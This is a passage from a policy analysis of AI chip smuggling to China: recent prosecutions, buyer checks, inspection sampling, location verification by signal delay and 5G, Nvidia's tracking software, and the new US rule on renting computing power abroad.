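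Super Micro's chief executive says the three deceived the company and broke its rules. The company has cut ties with them, and its independent directors have opened an investigation that also covers its wider export compliance. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it was also investigating Super Micro and had received only limited cooperation. The company disputes that.

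### Earthmade

Federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer in the Los Angeles area, on 1 October 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) lists three charges against him: conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he and others sent servers with Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore. They have not yet proved this in court.

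NDTV Profit notes that, at the time of the alleged shipments, advanced chips could be exported from the United States to Malaysia or Singapore without a license. Papers naming an end user in either country were therefore enough to get a shipment out without BIS first reviewing an application. Lui allegedly gave the manufacturers false papers of this kind and then used freight forwarders to send the servers on.

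According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, the indictment cites a purchase order of about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100 chips. A packing list shows them going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say that soon afterwards one of Lui's associates emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. The newspaper reports that the customer was the Chinese government, while NDTV Profit mentions only buyers in China.

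The purchase order also allows a rough estimate of the number of chips, since it works out to about $281,000 per server. At that price, $300 million buys about 1,066 servers, which at eight GPUs each would contain roughly 8,500 H100s. Their aggregate TPP would be about 135 million, more than eleven times the threshold for the November data center control.

This estimate could be far off. Some servers hold four GPUs instead of eight, which would halve the total. Lui is also accused of exporting A100s, an older chip with about a third of the H100's TPP, so some of the money may have gone to weaker hardware. And the $300 million may be what the Chinese buyers paid, not what Earthmade paid. If the buyers paid 50% more than Earthmade did, $300 million would represent only about 5,700 chips.

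### The Taiwan indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip than those in the Earthmade case. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China. The accused include employees of the Taiwan offices of Nvidia and Super Micro. The charges, like those against Lui, have not been proven.

If each server held eight GPUs, the 74 that reportedly got through in this case carried 592 B300s, with a combined TPP of about 33 million, equal to that of about 2,100 H100s. Earthmade's estimated total is about fourteen times larger in servers but only four times larger in computing power. As chips improve, smugglers can move the same computing power in fewer servers, so officials who track diversion by the number of servers will miss part of the change in computing power.

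If the authorities stopped the other 56 servers, they caught 43 per cent of the shipment.

### Which check would have worked

In each case, the buyer on paper was a company that was allowed to have the chips. In the American cases, the goods passed through countries to which they could then be exported without a license, and documents named a false end user. The accused in the Super Micro and Taiwan cases include employees of the companies whose products were diverted.

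The checks that might have worked differ from case to case:

| Case | Status in early December 2026 | Check most likely to have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty | Looking at the buyer's trading history and visiting its office |
| Super Micro | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw pleaded not guilty, Chang is at large | Confirming that the buyer had a data center able to run the servers |
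| Earthmade | Lui is charged | Contacting the named end users independently |
| Taiwan | Nine people are charged | A second check of the buyer by staff outside the local offices |

An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the 2,107 servers in the August count would need about 21 megawatts, not including cooling. Super Micro could have checked with a utility whether Company-1 had a connection of that size. The alleged false leases suggest that someone inside Super Micro asked about capacity and accepted a document as proof.

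Even with better questions, the compliance team might have lost the argument. If the allegations are true, the company did raise the right doubts, but a director with an interest in the sales helped to overcome them. Questions don't help much if the person who wants the sale can also end the inquiry. A company can reduce that risk by letting only its compliance staff lift a hold, and by having them choose the auditor.

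In the Earthmade case, the manufacturers relied on end-user papers from Lui. They could have looked up the named companies' contact details themselves and asked those companies whether they were expecting the servers. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. Shipping companies do not usually buy AI servers for themselves, so these payments were another warning sign. The manufacturers may not have seen them, since the money went to Earthmade, but Earthmade's bank was in a better position to notice.

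The table's entry for Taiwan is the least certain, because the right check depends on what the accused employees did. A manufacturer normally relies on its local staff to know local customers. If those staff were part of the scheme, their assurances were worthless, and only someone who did not rely on them could have checked the buyer's story.

Since 19 November BIS has required licenses for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which removes one of the conditions these routes depended on. A smuggler can also lie on a license application, but BIS then has a chance to examine the claim before the chips leave. The exemption for recipients with American headquarters is harder to assess. Lui would not have qualified merely by owning an American reseller, since the exemption depends on who takes delivery or uses the chips. Still, some American companies have little to lose at home, including Hao Global,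 which had almost nothing to lose.

Buyer checks sometimes stop a sale. Within two weeks of the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors charged three more people, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. Nvidia said its checks had screened out the people behind the plan and that it had supplied them with no GPUs, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and its statement covers only its own sales. If the statement is true, checking buyers before the sale succeeded where the audits of Company-1 failed.

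### Why 43 per cent is not a detection rate

The authorities stopped about two in five of the servers in the Taiwan case, but the share they catch across all smuggling could be much lower, because this figure covers only a scheme that prosecutors know about. If there were ten schemes of the same size and nine went unnoticed, the authorities would have stopped 56 servers out of 1,300, or about 4 per cent. Nobody knows how many schemes go undetected, and the number cannot be worked out from the court records.

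Even within a known scheme, the share of chips that reaches China depends on the total used for comparison. In the Houston case, about $50 million worth of chips reached China, which is less than a third of the $160.8 million worth that Hsu bought or tried to buy, but nearly equal to the $53 million he actually paid.

A count of prosecutions also leaves out some of the controls' successes. A seller who turns away a suspicious customer rarely produces a court case, and neither does a would-be smuggler who decides the risk is too high. Officials may seize a shipment without being able to charge anyone.

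Prosecutors are also more likely to find a large scheme than a small reseller who makes a few shipments and then stops, because a scheme involving many people leaves many more messages, bank transfers and potential witnesses. Police work can uncover a scheme that buyer checks missed. Covering Katy News reports that in May 2025 an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, and that federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

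Finally, charges come long after the alleged smuggling begins. Lui's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, and the indictment came in September 2026. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, nearly two and a half years before the charges. A fall in prosecutions next year would therefore be weak evidence that the November rule had reduced smuggling, and a rise could come entirely from shipments made before the rule existed.

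## Checking that chips stay where they were delivered

In most of the smuggling cases, investigators had to use shipping and payment records to work out where the servers had gone. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) observe in *5G CATS* that the chips themselves reported nothing. Checks after delivery could reveal diversion sooner, but export controls alone don't provide them. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the chip rules depend on someone being able to verify the user and the use after a sale, but give nobody the means to do it.

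*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, September 2026) reviews the methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. It is a guide to carrying out these methods, and most of its evidence comes from earlier work. Some of the methods are already in use, one is an early prototype, and others are only proposals.

### Registers and inspections

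An inspector can't tell that chips are missing without knowing which ones should be there. BIS has only part of that information. License applications and export filings show how many chips went to whom, but they are cumulative records of shipments and don't show what is in a building today. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. BIS does require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from Data Center Validated End Users, which are foreign data centers it has approved in advance.

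Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS register of chip serial numbers and owners. BIS could use it to compare reports from different companies. If two operators claimed the same serial number, BIS would know that at least one claim was wrong. The register would be less reliable for chips that change hands abroad, because BIS would need help from resellers and foreign governments to keep it current.

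Reporting duties require few BIS resources, but the reports are weak evidence on their own because an operator that has sold its chips can keep reporting that it has them. They are still useful because they commit the operator to a specific claim that an inspector can test, and because lying to BIS is itself a violation.

An auditor can also trace a random sample of chips through the paperwork, from the manufacturer's invoice to the destination warehouse's receipt. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents. They think it would work mainly against people of low to moderate sophistication.

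Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. Inspectors go to the data center, compare serial numbers with the list, and photograph what they find. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case show that inspectors can be deceived. To guard against this, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of everyone who meets them against names the company supplied beforehand, test that the equipment works, and look for signs of tampering on the labels.

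A stronger test is to have a running chip confirm its identity by signing a message with a secret key. Advanced AI chips contain such a key, and other devices can't imitate the signature, so a replica with the right sticker would fail. The test takes longer than reading labels, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first and using the key for confirmation.

Even a perfect inspection only proves that the chips were there that day. Inspectors can return, or they can watch by video between visits. In one form of video check, the company's staff walk through the building with a camera while an auditor tells them where to go. This saves travel costs, but a company could stage the scene or replace the live video with AI-generated footage. The auditor can make that harder with unexpected requests, such as asking the staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Avellar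 and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has used fixed cameras in tamper-indicating containers for similar purposes. Its early inspections concentrated on facilities that countries had declared, so they missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The problem is less severe for chips, because inspectors can notice when a chip is missing from a declared site. But they won't notice the loss of a chip that was never on any list.

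### How many chips to check

An inspector doesn't have to check every chip. Suppose that the records show 10,000 chips at a site and that 500 of them, or 5 per cent, are missing. If the inspector picks one serial number at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that the chip is there. If he picks *n* serial numbers, the chance that all of them are there is about 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, he has to bring that figure down to 0.05:

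n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

So he has to check 59 chips. The answer depends on the share of chips that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 5 per cent of 100,000 chips were missing, 59 checks would still be enough. Smaller thefts are much harder to find:

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Share missing | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
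| 1,000 | 10 per cent | 29 |
| 500 | 5 per cent | 59 |
| 100 | 1 per cent | 294 |
| 10 | 0.1 per cent | About 2,600 |

Sampling therefore works well for detecting diversion on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case, but not for detecting the loss of one server.

The calculation assumes that each check is independent, but chips usually leave a building in whole servers. An inspector who opens eight servers and checks all 64 GPUs inside has in effect made only eight checks, with about a one in three chance of finding missing chips. He would do better to check one GPU in each of 59 servers.

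Replicas also raise the number of checks needed, to 119 if the inspector recognizes a fake only half the time. The inspector has to choose the sample himself, as late as possible, because an operator who knows in advance which serial numbers will be checked only has to make sure those chips are in place.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a way to check a sample of chips without visiting the sites where they are kept. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and order the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within, say, 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine the chips and return them. With more time, an owner could bring a chip back from another country. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls. It would need the central register, secure storage at the embassies, and staff who can recognize a fake, so they suggest starting in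 a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

They expect the burden on owners to be small because data centers already replace chips that fail. In one study of 1,056 GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. But at that rate a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, so a request for 59 would more than double the number its operator has to remove. The burden would be much lighter if BIS spread its 59 requests over all the chips in a country, but it would then be testing whether a large share of the country's chips had gone, and could easily overlook chips missing from one site.

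### Timing a reply from the chip

One way to check a chip's location remotely is to measure signal delay. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The measured time includes the trip in both directions, so the calculation is:

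Greatest possible distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Leaving aside disputed islands, the nearest Chinese territory to Singapore is Hainan, roughly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fiber. So a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds isn't in China, even if the signal travels by radio, because the round trip to Hainan at the full speed of light would still take about 13 milliseconds.

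A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away, because cables rarely run in a straight line and busy equipment along the way can delay a message. A chip in Singapore might take 30 milliseconds to answer a server in the same city. BIS could therefore use a fast reply to rule out China for a particular chip, but it couldn't use a slow reply to prove that the chip was there. Still, if a chip never gave a fast reply in thousands of attempts, BIS would have a good reason to send an inspector.

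A 10-millisecond reply can't show that a chip licensed for Singapore is still there, because the 1,000 km circle around Singapore also includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta. More precise timing would help only up to a point. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center in Washington, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is less than 20 miles from Singapore.

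This matters more in Taiwan than in Singapore for keeping chips out of China, because Taiwan is only about 130 km from the Chinese mainland at the narrowest point. A signal can cross the strait and return in 1.3 milliseconds, so a server in Taiwan would have to be very near the chip, with a fast connection, to show that the chip isn't on the mainland.

The method also assumes that nobody has copied the chip's secret key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify such copying as the main security problem. With a copy of the key, a computer in Singapore could answer for a chip running in Shanghai, and the response times would suggest that the chip was in Singapore. An attacker who took control of a landmark server could also falsify the measurements.

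Ansari argues that governance hardware has to show when someone has tried to break into it, as the IAEA's seals do, but doesn't have to be impossible to break into. If a thief had to open the chip to extract the key, and could not do so without leaving marks, an inspector could find the damage later. This is one reason to combine timing checks with occasional visits.

Timing checks can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because chips have to be running and connected to a network to respond. This gap is important because smugglers can divert servers before anyone installs them. An owner who never connects the chips should arouse suspicion, but only if BIS knows when to expect them online.

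The cost is modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. They report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version. The H100 result shows that the basic technique can work on an existing chip, but not how well a full network would work against an operator trying to cheat.

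### The proposal to use 5G

An attacker who can't copy the key may instead move the chip to a forbidden place and relay messages over fiber between it and the approved site, so that the chip's genuine replies come from where the checker expects them. The relay adds about 10 microseconds of delay per kilometer. The checker's ability to notice this delay depends on how much reply times vary for a chip that hasn't been moved.

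Rajaraman and colleagues set the time limit so that an honest chip passes 99.9 per cent of the time. The difference between that limit and the fastest honest reply gives an attacker room to hide:

Distance the attacker can hide in km = 200 × (time limit − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

with both times in milliseconds. Every extra millisecond of variation hides about 100 km of fiber.

Their design, published in November 2026, would reduce the variation by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU. The chip would answer through a private cell at the data center, run by a licensed phone carrier rather than the chip's owner. The messages would then bypass the owner's servers and software. The chip would also report which cell it was using, and the checker would compare that with the carrier's records to make sure the attacker hadn't set up a fake cell.

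An ordinary 5G network is a poor tool for this. In the version the researchers simulated, a device could send data only once every 10 milliseconds. A relayed reply that arrived a few milliseconds late often caught the same sending slot as an honest one, so the delay disappeared into the waiting time. The researchers then simulated a low-delay 5G service with a sending slot every 1.25 milliseconds:

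| | Ordinary 5G | Low-delay 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Time limit minus fastest honest reply | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Estimated distance an attacker could hide | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay distance from which every reply failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

At 150 km, the low-delay version rejected only 27 per cent of relayed replies, but an attacker has to pass the check repeatedly. The researchers propose flagging any chip that fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. Applied to the simulated results, this rule flagged none of the 20 chips that replied without a relay, 14 of the 20 whose replies were relayed over 50 km, and all 20 whose replies were relayed over 100 km.

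Nobody has built this system. Each simulated cell served one chip, 300 meters from the antenna with a clear line of sight and no other traffic, while a real cell might have to serve thousands. The researchers did not simulate the check against the carrier's records. Their simulator also lacked two features that should make the low-delay service faster. They say a real cell could perform better or worse than their figures.

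The results also depend on the phone carrier. If it used one-millisecond time slots in place of the quarter-millisecond slots in the main simulation, the distance an attacker could hide would rise from 260 km to 973 km. And since the radio has to be inside the chip's package, the design would do nothing about chips that Nvidia has already sold. (It would also stop a chip from computing if it kept failing its checks.)

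The extra precision would be most useful near a border. Singapore is 2,000 km from Hainan, so one genuine fast reply over an ordinary wired connection there would be enough to show that the chip was not in China at that moment.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can check where chips are. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia says the software now monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

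TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains how Fleet Intelligence works. A program that the operator installs on its servers collects data about the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. The program works on the H100's generation of chips and the two that followed. On the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also use cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

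EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the tracking uses server data and communication delay to determine location. But TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia hasn't explained how it will verify location in audits, or when the requirement will start.

Rajaraman and colleagues object that the operator can turn off or remove the program because it runs on machines the operator controls. Nvidia could notice the resulting gap in the reports and investigate, but it would have to be willing to act against a paying customer. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for customers who refuse.

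The figure of 100,000 GPUs is weak evidence about smuggling, because the software has been voluntary until now, and a company that planned to send its chips to China had no reason to install it. The new requirement will be a better test, but it doesn't cover every kind of buyer, such as a shell company that claims it will use the servers itself and so is not a neocloud.

Honest operators may welcome the software if it helps them get export licenses. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt it for that reason. He also complained that properly vetted customers in Malaysia now face a new layer of compliance. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers after delivery.

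### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the Act needed to go into the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law, but congressional leaders had not released the final text when Eastland wrote.

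The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting diversion for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the ways to meet the requirement, so the chips wouldn't necessarily need a tracking device. The department would have a year to choose which options to require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the Commerce Secretary could waive parts of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

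Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be random. The objection is sound because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow or fake whatever is missing. The committee's wording would allow the Commerce Department to order surprise inspections but not require it to.

The chip industry has opposed the Act. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. His account is hard to confirm,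 but the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software strongly suggest that rough location checks are feasible. Whether location checks would be reliable against a determined smuggler is still untested.

### Who would do the checking

BIS has too few staff to visit many data centers. It posts export control officers abroad to make such checks, but in 2025 it reportedly had only one for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Its budget that year was about $191 million, which also had to pay for licensing, rule-writing and enforcement at home. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027. They think even this wouldn't fully close the gap, and they also blame outdated technology.

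They would therefore give much of the work to private auditors accredited by BIS. No accreditation system exists yet. BIS could design one in which it assigns the auditors itself, instead of letting the exporter or the data center choose, to avoid anything like the "friendly" auditor alleged in the Super Micro case.

Tips from insiders could help BIS decide where to send its few staff. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. That would add to the bureau's workload, but a tip about a particular warehouse is a better reason for an expensive trip than random selection.

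### Counting racks

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that fears of smuggling were exaggerated. He said advanced AI chips come in large, heavy server racks, so the United States can check on them by sending someone to the data center to count them.

His argument is reasonable for the largest systems. At 72 chips to a rack, 10,000 chips fill about 139 racks, which one person could count in a morning. The argument is weaker for the smaller eight-GPU servers. An inspector who only counts can also mistake a replica for real hardware.

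Someone also has to count the chips on site. In the autumn of 2026, Bloomberg reported finding servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data center in Shanghai. Their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A proper count at the Malaysian customer's site could have shown that the servers were gone.

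The main reply to Sacks is that a count doesn't show who is using the chips. A data center in Johor could have every rack in place, with the right serial numbers and chips that respond to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, while a company in Shanghai used all of the data center's computing power remotely.

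## Controlling chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Before 19 November 2026, the operator in Johor could have argued that it was breaking no American law, because it had not moved its chips and BIS had said that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS has tried to close that gap with section 744.24 of the EAR, the data center control that took effect that day.

### Why renting was outside the rules

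BIS gave that advice in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly held that a company was not exporting software if it kept the program on an American server and let foreigners use it from abroad, as long as they couldn't download it. Both opinions came years before the first controls on AI chips.

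In May 2025 BIS came closer to restricting rental with a policy statement about companies that rent out computing power to train AI models for Chinese firms, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS told suppliers to treat such a customer as a red flag for military-intelligence use or weapons of mass destruction. But a red flag only obliges the supplier to look further, and a supplier could presumably conclude that a shopping company was not building weapons.

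Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The House approved it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill will lapse unless the Senate also passes it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

BIS applied its new control to the chips instead. Section 744.24 requires a license to export, re-export or transfer chips, depending on who will rent them. BIS's legal position looks strongest for new shipments, because export licenses have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods. It looks weaker when BIS treats a change of customer as a transfer even though the chips don't move.

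BIS's claim that its 2023 requirement already covered customers renting more than half of a data center is also open to doubt. National Law Review calls the argument "regulatory prestidigitation". The words "for an entity" support the claim, but the example in an earlier text of the regulation is a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located outside China, which would have the chips itself. And if training models for Chinese companies at mostly rented-out sites already required a license, it is odd that BIS called it only a red flag in 2025.

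### How section 744.24 works

Suppose a server maker wants to sell H100 servers to a data center in Japan. Sales to Japan don't automatically require a license, so whether this one does depends on who rents the data center's computing power.

The maker first checks whether any of the data center's customers belong to companies headquartered in Macau or one of the 22 D:5 countries, tracing ownership to the ultimate parent as it would for a direct buyer.

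Next, the maker adds up how much computing power these customers receive or will receive. A license is required if the total exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP. WilmerHale describes the total as covering all restricted companies at the site, so two Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would put the data center over the limit. National Law Review refers instead to access for "a company", which might give each customer its own limit, but a cautious seller will add the customers' computing power together.

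The count also includes "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". The link can be physical or digital, according to Holland & Knight. If an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Osaka and another 500 in Tokyo, and the company uses them as one pool, the operator has to count them together.

The control also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, it applies if the Japanese data center rents to a start-up from Singapore that trains models for a company in Hangzhou, or to a customer that provides advanced AI models to a Chinese company. (The rule calls advanced AI "Super Intelligence".) Read literally, the second case could include a developer that trains a model for the world market and has one Chinese client. The server maker may therefore have to learn what the data center's customers do for their own clients.

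The maker needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which the EAR defines broadly. BIS wants the data center's customer checks to cover indirect ownership and control so that a Chinese company can't escape the rule through a spinoff or restructuring.

BIS presumes that the server maker has knowledge if the data center operator cannot or will not provide enough information, unless the maker resolves the doubt before going ahead. The maker has to treat an operator's silence as a warning even if the operator promised its customers confidentiality for ordinary reasons, so operators that want to buy more chips will probably have to rewrite their contracts.

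When a license is required, no license exception is available, and BIS reviews each application case by case. Legal 500 notes that the rule doesn't list the factors BIS will consider. So an operator can't tell in advance whether BIS will give the most weight to the customer's identity, the amount of computing power, or the kind of model the customer wants to train.

These requirements apply only to foreign data centers. National Law Review points out that chips in an American data center haven't been exported, so the rule doesn't cover computing power that a Chinese company rents there. The Remote Access Security Act might be better suited to controlling those rentals, since its supporters want BIS to control remote access directly.

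### Existing customers and recommender systems

Data centers that already rent a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, and according to Legal 500, the rule does not specify what happens if BIS has not decided in time.

The penalty for continuing without a license is also unclear. BIS threatens such operators with "future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licenses would exempt operators from, or define "significant", though BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind. The threat may be enough to deter operators that plan to keep buying American chips, but those that already have all the chips they want have less to lose.

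The new deadline departs from BIS guidance of 31 May 2026, under which bona fide data center operators did not have to stop using installed chips "until further notice".

The 90 days are also long enough for a customer to train a large model before it loses access. A customer with 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in that time if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵.

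The license requirement has one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each person. These systems must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exception doesn't cover systems that incorporate generative models, which produce text, images or other new content.

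The exception lets Chinese shopping and video companies serve foreign users from foreign data centers. It is hard to enforce because the same GPU can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The operator can see that the chips are in use, but may not be able to tell what they are running without inspecting the customer's software. The restriction on generative models may also become harder to apply as companies build these models into ordinary recommendation tools.

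### What 12 million TPP buys

BIS didn't translate the threshold into hardware, so National Law Review made its own estimates:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips, or 95 eight-GPU servers |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
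| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

In the last row, whether the operator needs a license depends on the datasheet figure used for the B300. At a TPP of 54,000 each, the 216 chips in three racks have an aggregate TPP of about 11.7 million, just under the limit. At 56,000, the figure used earlier, they have about 12.1 million, and the operator needs a license.

The threshold is low compared with earlier policy. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new threshold. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. A customer can reach the new threshold with 95 H100 servers, using only part of a much smaller site. At 10 kilowatts each, those servers draw about 1 megawatt, not including cooling.

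It still allows a useful amount of training. To estimate how much, multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice (their utilization), and the time in seconds. For 758 H100s running at 40 per cent utilization for 90 days:

758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a little over a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4. One such cluster would need about two years and a month to reach that estimate. Training a model on the scale of today's frontier would take far more, but a company could train smaller models, adapt existing ones and run experiments without going over the limit. It could also do about twice as many operations in the same time by training with 8-bit arithmetic, without changing the H100's TPP.

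The limit is tighter for the B300. BIS counts the chip's fast 4-bit arithmetic, so only 214 chips fit within the 12 million limit. But a customer that trains at 16 bits can't use that speed, and 214 B300s provide about 36 per cent less 16-bit computing power than 758 H100s.

### Staying under the limit

A Chinese company might rent chips totaling just under 12 million TPP from each of nine unconnected operators. Together these would amount to about 6,800 H100s, enough to perform roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Each operator would be under the limit and might not know about the other eight.

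The company would have trouble using all these chips to train one model. During training, the chips have to exchange results constantly, and slow connections between distant sites leave many of them idle. Connecting the sites could also make them "linked data centers", in which case the company's total of about 108 million TPP would count against the limit. But BIS would have to show that the suppliers or operators knew about the connection, which would be difficult if the company had set it up.

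Running a finished model is much easier to divide among sites than training one. The company could put a copy at each site and send users to the nearest one, and the sites would not need to work together. It could also run a different experiment at each site. The threshold is therefore better at preventing one very large training run than at limiting the total computing power a company rents. This is a serious weakness if Brookings is right that inference and research are taking a growing share of computing power.

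The 2023 requirement makes it somewhat harder to use many small operators, at least as BIS now interprets it. That requirement has no 12 million threshold, so a Chinese company can be well under the new limit and still rent too large a share of a small data center. Here is how the two tests would apply to a single Chinese customer:

| H100s in the data center | H100s the customer rents | Share of the data center | TPP rented | Which control applies |
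|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60 per cent | 9.5 million | 2023 requirement |
| 2,000 | 700 | 35 per cent | 11.1 million | Neither |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 per cent | 15.8 million | Section 744.24 |

To stay outside both controls, the company has to find operators large enough that about 700 H100s make up less than half of their capacity. BIS reviews applications under the 2023 requirement with a presumption of denial, but it reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case. The customer in the last row may therefore have a better chance of getting its chips than the customer in the first row, even though it wants 400 more.

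### Megaspeed

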